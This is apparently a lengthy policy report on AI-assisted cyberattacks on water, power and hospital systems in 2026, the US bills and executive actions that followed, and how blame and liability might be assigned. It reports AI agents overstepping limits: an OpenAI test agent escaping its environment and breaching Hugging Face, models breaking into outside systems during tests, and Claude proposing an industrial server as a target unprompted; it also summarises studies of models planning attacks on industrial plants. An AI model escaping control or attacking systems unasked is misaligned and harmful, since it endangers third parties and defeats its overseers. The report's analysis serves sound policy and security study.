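An attacker who can send commands to a plant still needs to know which commands would do harm. The teams behind the Ukrainian power cuts and Triton spent much of their time gaining this kind of knowledge. A commentary from RUSI, a London defense think tank, lists operations against physical systems among the areas where human skill might still add something that AI cannot.

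Two studies in the autumn of 2026 suggest that this barrier is getting lower. The first tested Claude on the kind of PLCs that water utilities use. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that Claude could help hackers exploit flaws in the devices and develop strategies for attacking them. The next day, a trade press article by Fadilpašić (2026), *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, described the situation as "not disastrous just yet."

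The second study came from Frenos, the security company whose chief executive had commented on the August scripts. Its researchers gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a particular objective. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 required a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, gives these success rates:

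| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The 90 percent success rate is for planning an attack, not for causing a blackout. The models did not carry out their plans, so the study could not measure how many would have failed because of a wrong assumption about the plant. The models also received information that a real attacker would first have to collect. Frenos sells security testing to the companies it is warning. It did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison or check whether the best models are publicly available.

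Another puzzling result, in the middle of the table, is that a foreign open-weight model did better than three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier. Some of those three may have refused to help, though this is only a guess. If so, the result reflects safeguards as well as ability. The figures may also be too low. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that his researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that a better one could have helped the models.

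The two studies suggest that AI gives an outsider a good general knowledge of industrial equipment. A specialist quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* worries that hacktivists could learn how control loops work from models, which can take in any number of public manuals and technical drawings. According to Help Net Security, the security company Kaspersky thinks industrial companies increase this risk by asking public models about their own technical problems.

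A manual describes how a pump works but not what depends on that pump in a particular town. An attacker would have to learn this from the utility's internal documents or by experimenting. A model can read stolen documents quickly, so it may help here too, but none of these tests shows how well it would do at an unfamiliar working plant.

### Causing damage that lasts

Causing some effect is often easy. The hackers in July did it by changing passwords and network addresses, and the models in Booz Allen's laboratory moved equipment within minutes. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt a service. An amateur who sends an AI agent to explore a water utility might stop a pump without meaning to, or without understanding why it stopped.

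Making the effect last is much harder. Staff restored service within hours in Ukraine in 2015 and in Braham. To prevent such a quick recovery, an attacker would have to damage machinery that takes weeks to replace, disable protective equipment as well, or attack so many places at once that there aren't enough technicians.

No published test of AI has measured whether an attack could cause damage that repair crews couldn't quickly fix, so any estimate for this stage is mostly guesswork. AI might help an attacker find a weak point that the staff had overlooked, but heavy equipment usually has mechanical protections that no computer controls. Russia's military hackers, who had far more experience than an amateur using a chatbot, failed to disable protective devices near Kyiv in 2016.

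AI is more likely to help with scale. At $168 each, a hundred runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's would cost about $17,000, a small sum for a criminal group and almost nothing for a government. Thomas also noted that AI is patient and doesn't need sleep. A hundred attacks at once could turn hours of disruption into days. But the July campaign reached that many targets with very simple methods, so attacks on this scale don't require AI either.

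### More attacks without worse ones

Lower skill requirements can increase the number of attacks even if no single attack becomes more harmful. Suppose 1,000 novices and 100 technically experienced people each try one simple attack on a small utility in a year. Without AI, 10 percent of the novices and 40 percent of the experienced people succeed. With AI, the success rate rises by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for experienced people, the increases Aguirre and colleagues estimated for their easiest attack.

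| | Attempts | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 100 | 280 |
| Experienced people | 100 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 1,100 | 140 | 325 |

Successful attacks more than double, and novices account for almost all of the increase. If each attack interrupts water service for two hours, the typical victim is no worse off than before.

The risk of a disaster still goes up. Suppose one in a thousand of these attacks kills someone through bad luck, for example because the water supply fails during a large fire. The chance of at least one such death in a year then rises from about 13 percent to about 28 percent, even though no attacker has become more dangerous.

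Only the 18 and 5 points come from an experiment, and they are uncertain estimates for computer networks in general. The other numbers are invented for the example. The calculation also leaves out people who would not have attempted an attack without AI. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack, perhaps partly by motivating them to continue, so AI might also increase the number of attempts.

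### What officials expect

On June 22, 2026, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that frontier models would fundamentally transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote.

AI companies made a similar prediction on August 27, a month after the Minnesota attacks. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the more than 100 signers of an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signers predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk and asked for a rapid effort to fix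 old weaknesses while defenders still had time.

Many of the signers sell AI or security products, and the letter recommends that organizations use more of both, which is a reason to discount its urgency a little. But the companies also admitted that their own kind of product could help hackers shut down a hospital, and that admission doesn't obviously help them sell it.

The main alternative view is that AI saves attackers time, but they mostly use it to exploit weaknesses that organizations should have fixed years ago. The NCSC made this case most clearly in its November account of the rise in AI-assisted attacks, where it wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools were also easy to detect because they generated a lot of conspicuous network activity, though future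 tools might be stealthier.

The same agencies often hold both views, which are less opposed than they sound. An old weakness that nobody had time to exploit becomes dangerous once searching for it takes almost no effort. The NCSC's parent agency belongs to the alliance that issued the June warning, and the NSA's copy of that statement says success will come from "getting the basics right." Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said on November 3 that Britain faced a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, though "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us," according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

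The June warning has partly come true. Software makers soon began issuing patches at record rates, a sign that AI was finding flaws quickly, but in September there was no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was seeing a rise in AI-assisted attacks. But five months after the warning, nobody had publicly tied AI to a power or water outage lasting several days.

The NCSC has also forecast that AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to hit British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*; Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). British intelligence assessments normally use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80 to 90 percent. But a few hours of disruption in one company's offices could be enough to fulfil the forecast. According to the annual review's chapter on AI, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), attackers are expected to gain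 speed, scale and efficiency, but AI is unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

Australian officials have reached a similar conclusion. *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government's yearly risk review now calls AI a "dominant threat multiplier" for energy, water and health. Australia's cyber agency responded to more than 1,500 incidents in the year to June 2026, up 20 percent from the year before. That increase was much slower than the improvement in AI over the same period, and the count includes incidents that had nothing to do with AI.

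Trends in AI capability suggest faster change. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete, measured by the time a person would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast. It is also based on tasks done on computers, so it is weak evidence of how quickly models will learn to damage physical equipment such as turbines.

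### Help for defenders

Defenders can use the same models. When AISI let several of them examine its live systems, they found critical flaws that its staff had missed, which the institute then fixed. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the institute and the NCSC also recommend using AI to make systems harder to attack, detect intruders and automate the response. Horne said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month.

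Some countermeasures exploit the weaknesses of AI attackers. Booz Allen says its methods reduced autonomous attackers' success by more than 95 percent in tests, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. The company is describing its own product, and attackers would adapt if many organizations used these methods.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker can let an agent make mistakes on someone else's network, but a defender who lets an agent change settings automatically may interrupt the service it is supposed to protect. The NCSC does not yet consider autonomous defenses mature enough to rely on.

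The gap is probably widest at plants, utilities and hospitals, where much of the equipment is slow or impossible to patch. AI could alert a small water utility to an exposed controller in minutes, but someone would still have to drive out and disconnect it.

### Water, power and hospitals compared

The table gives rough judgments of how likely it is that an attack in which AI provided real help will cause each level of harm somewhere in the world by the end of 2027. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 percent, "likely" means 60 to 90 percent, "possible" means 25 to 60 percent, "unlikely" means 5 to 25 percent, and "very unlikely" means below 5 percent. The judgments don't come from a formula, and other people could reasonably put several of them one step higher or lower.

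| | Local, for hours | Regional, for days | Deaths, or weeks without service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Very likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Power | Possible | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Hospitals | Very likely | Likely | Likely, but hard to prove |

Water systems are the easiest physical targets. Many have exposed controllers, few have security staff, and hackers were already using AI to write scripts for industrial controllers in August. A disruption lasting days would probably come from many small attacks at once, or from a utility mistakenly restoring altered programs. Deaths are less likely because people can boil water or buy bottled water, and most utilities would quickly notice a loss of pressure. The danger would be greater during a heat wave or a fire.

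The power grid is better defended, at least at the high-voltage level, where American companies have had binding security rules since 2008. Cyberattacks have rarely cut the power even in Ukraine, where Russian hackers have had years of practice. State teams that already have the skills are the most likely to succeed. Dragos reported that a group it calls KAMACITE studied American industrial devices from March to July 2025 and scanned "entire control loops," according to SecurityBrief US. AI could shorten that kind of preparation, but whether such a team then causes a blackout depends more on what its government decides than on its tools, so a war would change the estimate far more than a new model would.

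AI-assisted hacking is most likely to kill someone at a hospital. An attacker only has to disable the hospital's office systems, which is the part of an attack that models have done best in tests, and criminals already make money from such attacks. Ransomware was probably killing patients before AI played any known part in it. If AI lets gangs attack more hospitals, more patients will probably die even if each attack is no worse than before.

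In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, and to extort them. The hacker threatened to publish the data but did not lock the victims' computers, so the campaign did not affect patients the way ransomware does.

Hospitals rarely publish enough about an attack for outsiders to tell whether AI contributed, and a ransomware gang has no reason to mention it. The Synnovis case showed how hard it is to link a death to an attack. Investigators would also need the attackers' conversations with an AI model to link a death to that model. They had such conversations in Monterrey.

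## April to December 2026: what moved Washington towards rules for AI models

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration mostly left AI companies alone. By early December it was reviewing the most capable models before release, with the companies' consent. Members of Congress had also drafted three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had passed. The sponsors mostly worried about how well new models could hack, and about models that had broken into other companies' systems without being told to. The attacks on American water systems began in late July, after several of these steps, and the main sponsors and advocates usually cited other events.

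### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model too dangerous to release publicly. Mythos later completed both of the British institute's simulated attacks. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the model partly inspired a draft executive order on AI safety. President Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

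Trump signed a new version of a previously shelved AI executive order on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR calls it scaled back, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two versions nearly identical, so the changes were probably modest.

In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

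The order set federal agencies deadlines of 30 or 60 days. It invited model providers to take part but placed no requirements on AI companies. It also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and CISA to help rural hospitals, local utilities and others get security tools, including access to covered models where appropriate.

Trump referred to "new national security considerations" but did not name an attack as the reason. He also said his administration refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation." Even so, asking to see models before release was a large change for his administration.

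### The export controls on Anthropic

The government imposed binding limits on a model provider once that summer, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. Anthropic said the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

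The export controls were a response to possible misuse by people, not to an attack. Like the TSA after the Colonial shutdown, the Commerce Department could act without waiting for Congress. But export controls are a clumsy way to deal with a faulty safeguard. They also cut off Americans, presumably including some who were using the models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

### The Hugging Face breach and the bills of July 23

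In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent ran on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI said that it had been testing how well its models could carry out complex attacks and that the agent had escaped from the test environment. No criminal or foreign government was involved. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections for future tests.

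On July 23, House members introduced two bills that would bind AI developers. The more comprehensive was the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Two House committees have jurisdiction over the bill, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. Larger developers would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organization to continuously assess whether they were controlling the risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas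 California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model, initially for 45 days, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and ignoring the order could cost $10 million a day.

In exchange, the bill would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on the same subjects. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that state laws would lose their force immediately while the outside assessors would take years to set up. ARI also complained that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model.

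Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited the model that had just escaped its developer's test environment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors had released the bill's predecessor on June 4, before the escape, so the escape doesn't explain the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill.

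The other bill, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch." The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. Lieu warned of AI systems that could "go rogue." The Hugging Face breach may have sped up the bill, but the idea was at least two years old, since California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

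### The August framework

The first Minnesota water systems were attacked three days after the two bills appeared. A week later, on August 3, an official confirmed that the administration had finished its voluntary framework for reviewing new models but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The June order had given agencies until August 1, 60 days, to design the framework, so the timing does not suggest that the attacks prompted it.

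The White House described the framework in general terms to a handful of technology companies but did not publish it. By early September, more than two dozen advocates on the left and right were asking for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what the government would do if a model proved very good at attacking a power company.

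### A resignation and the Senate talks

The next push for legislation came in early September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, partly because people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week.

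Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with Republicans Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. LaCasse writes that people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive. But aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one Klobuchar and Thune had moved through committee in the previous Congress. The resignation probably revived an existing proposal.

The negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care", meaning that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

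OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national requirements at the same time. This was partly consistent with its opposition to SB 1047 in 2024, when one of its arguments was that national security risks were a federal responsibility.

The Senate's bipartisan AI safety talks had stalled by September 29, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who called OpenAI's conduct "reckless," was planning a Senate investigation of the company's part in the Hugging Face breach.

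### The White House's case against regulation

Trump rejected the premise of the September talks. He called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes a more practical argument from him: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

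The June export controls support this to some extent, since officials had taken two models offline within weeks of their release. But that power depends on officials learning about a problem and choosing to act, and it gives companies no standard to meet beforehand.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, argued instead that AI companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. His point about China applies to proposals such as the ban on developing superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing. It is a weaker objection to audits or incident reports, which would delay development far less.

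A better version of the argument about foreign competition applies to cyberattacks. American regulators cannot control foreign open-weight models, and the best of these are only months behind the frontier in hacking. Strict American rules might therefore only delay hackers' access to a dangerous ability by a few months. That delay would still help utilities if they used it to disconnect exposed controllers.

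Some Republicans disagreed with Trump about the danger but shared his preference for letting the industry lead. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax". He suggested that companies first work out how to regulate themselves, and that Congress could then write some of their rules into law.

### The accord of September 29

The administration took something close to that approach. In mid-September Johnson had announced that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. On September 29 Trump issued another executive order, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted an accord with four safety commitments.

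The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. Each company promised to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

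The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and the NSA decides which models the June order covers. Trahan argued in September that the Commerce Department should be in charge instead, with the work visible to the public "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus." Secrecy has some justification when officials are testing whether a model can break into a power station. But after an attack, it might also prevent a utility from finding out whether the government had reviewed the model or what officials had concluded.

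### Voluntary review or approval in practice

Accounts differ on whether a company needs the government's permission to release a model. The June order and the September accord are voluntary. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" make the administration's current approach official.

Both descriptions are largely right. No federal law requires developers to submit models for review, and refusing would not violate the June order. But a developer that refused would have to consider how else the government might respond, since the export controls had shown that the Commerce Department could make a company withdraw a model from all its users. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some testing "informally" and that he wanted a more formal process.

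Criticism of Anthropic's proposal also suggests that the government already has some power to stop a release. The company had been circulating a draft bill to legislators, and it leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model.

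The review is therefore best described as legally voluntary, with strong pressure on companies to take part. The strength of that pressure would become clear only if a company released a model over the government's objections. In emergencies, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have replaced this informal pressure with suspension orders, which developers could have challenged at a hearing and in court. These orders would have been the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

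### The bills of November and December

After the election, legislators returned with stricter proposals. On November 19 Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, followed by a draft in early December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

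On December 3 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development." Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, but Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version.

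All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim and his coauthors. They consider SAFE the strongest and point out that it was the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its main drawback is that most measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

The SAFE sponsors gave much the same reasons as supporters of legislation had in July and September. Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies wrote their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." She said unchecked AI threatened critical infrastructure, among other things. Beyer referred to recent AI incidents and warnings from experts, but neither he nor Jacobs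 mentioned the water attacks.

Also on November 19, twenty-six House members launched an AI safety caucus. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) observes that seven were Republicans, a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulation. The caucus cannot make binding rules, but it plans to promote bipartisan bills and bring in outside experts.

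### What the measures would do about hackers

Legislators who worry about models acting on their own may write rules that don't apply to a hacker who directs one. The table compares the measures on this point.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Cyberattacks by people using a model |
|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Federal agencies | Prosecution of attackers; voluntary tests of models' hacking ability |
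| June export controls | Anthropic, for part of June | The reason for the controls |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Nobody yet; would bind frontier developers | Covered above a high threshold, if the model helps with a "cyber weapon" |
| Kill switch bill | Nobody yet; would bind developers of the most powerful models | CISA would decide which incidents count |
| Senate draft | Nobody; the talks stalled | Possibly covered by the duty of care |
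| September accord | Nobody; six companies made pledges | No specific deadline |
| SAFE AI Act | Nobody yet; would bind frontier developers | Could be part of the testing; liability uncertain |
| MONITOR Act | Nobody yet; would bind developers of advanced models | Could be a reason to refuse a license |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the clearest about misuse. Like California's SB 53, it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But it also covers a model that helps people develop or release a cyber weapon, if that help is "not publicly available" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The definition can therefore apply even when a person directs the attack.

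The bill does not define "cyber weapon," so a court might have to decide whether a short script that locks a pump controller is one. The bill also uses California's thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. Neither the hypothetical attack on a regional water system nor anything publicly known about the July attacks would meet either threshold. The August scripts for Siemens controllers relied on public information and a free software library, which would help a developer argue that its model had added nothing new.

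Under the bill, a developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. If a hacker used the model in an attack, the developer would generally have to report it only if it caused catastrophic harm, although large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks they found. A developer would probably have to report an escape like the one at OpenAI, but would not have to report an attack in which a hacker used its model to shut down a town's water.

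Hashim and his coauthors write that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The clause's scope depends on whose intent counts. If a hacker tells a model to stop a pump and it does, the hacker intended the result but the developer did not. The clause would more clearly cover a model that a hacker asked to steal data but that attacked the pump on its own initiative. In the Monterrey intrusion, Claude went partway towards this when it recommended the utility's industrial server as a target without the hacker asking it to.

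SAFE's other provisions may be more useful against hackers. Government evaluators could test how much a model helps someone attack a water plant, and the commerce secretary could block its release. Both would depend on the standards the regulator writes.

Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A town that lost its water supply in an AI-assisted cyberattack would be a third party, but it would still have to identify the model used and show that the model contributed to the harm.

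A kill switch would be a poor defense against most hackers. It could stop a campaign that relied on a hosted model, but it would also cut off hospitals and utilities that used the same model to protect themselves. Closing the hacker's account would be better if the provider could identify it. A kill switch also wouldn't stop copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Whether the water attacks added anything

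Mythos Preview is the best-supported candidate for what triggered federal action. It came before the June order and the draft of the FRONTIER Act, and people involved cited it as a reason for both. It also led Trahan to accept a compromise that other Democrats had refused for months, and led an administration that had avoided AI oversight to ask to see models before release. The evidence is weaker on the fourth test, whether the resulting rule binds the party implicated, because the order did not bind Anthropic or any other provider and the bill has not passed.

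The Hugging Face breach helped sustain the legislative effort more than it helped start it. When the House caucus began in November, its founders cited the breach and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had also broken into outside organizations. The September letter to Senate leaders by ARI (2026) and allied groups cited whistleblowers as well as incidents involving AI agents. Other bills had different causes. The sponsors of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act said they were responding to a July statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees, who asked the government to help make it possible to slow automated AI development (Office of Rep. Whitesides).

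The water attacks cannot have caused the June order, the export controls or either of the July bills, which all came before July 26. They probably did not affect the August framework either. They could have influenced the Senate talks, the accord, the caucus and the December bills, but the stated reasons for these mostly concern other matters.

ARI and its allies wanted binding federal standards for AI, but they did not use the water attacks as an argument in their letter, even though the attacks were only seven weeks old and an obvious event to cite. They may have thought the connection to AI was too weak, and if so, they were right to leave the attacks out.

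The best evidence that the attacks did matter is the caucus's one-page summary, which Smalley quotes. In it, the caucus warned that AI had "drastically reduced the technical skills required for offensive cyber operations" and that attackers using it threatened critical infrastructure. The first point had already appeared in very similar words in the federal advisory of August 19 on AI-written scripts. The caucus may have had that advisory in mind, and readers who remembered the summer's boil-water notices would have found the warning easier to believe.

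The order of events also suggests that disruptions to water supplies may have influenced legislators who did not mention them in press releases. In July the leading House bill had no binding federal safety standards and would have overridden state laws. By December legislators had proposed mandatory standards and licensing, and none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. In between, voters and legislators experienced the water disruptions, among other events, and more than half of voters called AI a major issue in polling around the election.

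But other events in those months explain the change at least as well. Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into real systems during tests, and leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. The language about infrastructure was not new, since Trump's June order had already mentioned hospitals and utilities and the FRONTIER Act already covered help with cyber weapons. The water attacks may have made these concerns more vivid, but no federal measure on AI developers clearly depended on the attacks.

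The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again. Hashim and his coauthors note that Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump can still veto what it passes. When sponsors reintroduce their bills, they will have another chance to add hackers' use of AI against infrastructure to the reasons they give, and to specify whether a developer is responsible when a person told the AI to carry out the attack.

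## Who would be blamed for a larger attack

After a larger attack, politicians would probably decide whom to blame before anyone could prove which AI model the hackers had used, or whether they had used one. The first pipeline rules took three weeks, but investigators have usually needed longer to establish what a model contributed to an attack, and lawsuits against suppliers take years.

### Finding out which model a hacker used

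The best evidence is the hacker's own files, which researchers had in the Monterrey case. Even then, Dragos published its analysis about four months after the break-in.

A more careful hacker leaves only the finished script on the victim's computers. An investigator can sometimes guess that a model wrote it, as CERT Polska did, but can't tell which one. Signs that a model wrote the code will become less useful as honest programmers also let models write most of their code.

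A company that hosts the model has much better records. It may have the hacker's requests, the model's replies and the payment details, and investigators can compare their timestamps with the victim's logs. But investigators have to know which company to ask, and that company may have deleted the records or promised a business customer not to keep any. If a hacker divides the work among several companies' models, each company has only part of the evidence.

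The AI provider is sometimes the first to notice an attack. Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign quickly, about two months after detecting it. But a company that found evidence of a fatal hospital attack in its logs would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and neither SB 53 nor any federal law clearly requires it to report an attack that a person directed.

If the hackers used an open-weight model, there may be no company that investigators can ask about its use. Police could find the model's files by seizing the hackers' computers, but they are unlikely to be able to do this if the hackers work for a foreign intelligence service. The victim country's own intelligence agencies might identify the model but refuse to explain how they know. Even if the model is identified, it may be unclear who is to blame, because someone other than its developer may have retrained it to remove its refusals.

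Courts may also demand evidence that a company wants to keep secret. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, had this problem in October 2026, after asking a judge to hold NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, in contempt of her order to stay off WhatsApp. According to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), a Meta engineer had found 23 accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO. WhatsApp withheld the details because they could help spyware companies avoid detection. The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" and had not provided clear and convincing evidence.

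An ordinary suit for damages has a lower standard of proof than contempt, but an AI company or an intelligence agency would face much the same choice between keeping evidence secret and disclosing it to prove a claim.

Secrecy can also hurt defendants. Earlier in the same case, NSO made its source code available only to Israeli citizens in Israel, and Hamilton responded by treating it as established that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's servers in California. If an AI company refused to hand over its logs, a court could likewise assume that they contained evidence against it. A company that had routinely deleted its logs before anyone sued would probably be safer, which gives providers a reason to keep fewer records unless a law requires them.

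### When a crime ends the supplier's responsibility

Someone who sues for negligence in the United States generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. A supplier can answer that the criminal's act was the real cause, which lawyers call a superseding cause. This defense works best when nobody could have expected the crime, and it tends to fail when the risk of that crime is the reason the defendant's conduct was careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door after several burglaries can't avoid liability just by blaming the next burglar.

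Hackers' misuse of AI models is now foreseeable. Providers test for it before release, and the leaders of several providers warned of it in their August 2026 open letter.

But foreseeability alone does not make a provider liable. Courts are often reluctant to hold that a company owes a duty to strangers whom its customers might harm, and a provider that took reasonable precautions was not negligent even if those precautions failed. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter and other social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to keep the Islamic State off their services. The ruling interpreted a federal anti-terrorism law and doesn't decide negligence claims, but providers of general-purpose models would cite it.

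Victims might not have to prove carelessness if the model counts as a product, because a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. American courts have sometimes treated software as a product, and often as a service or as information. In an early ruling in May 2025, one federal trial judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

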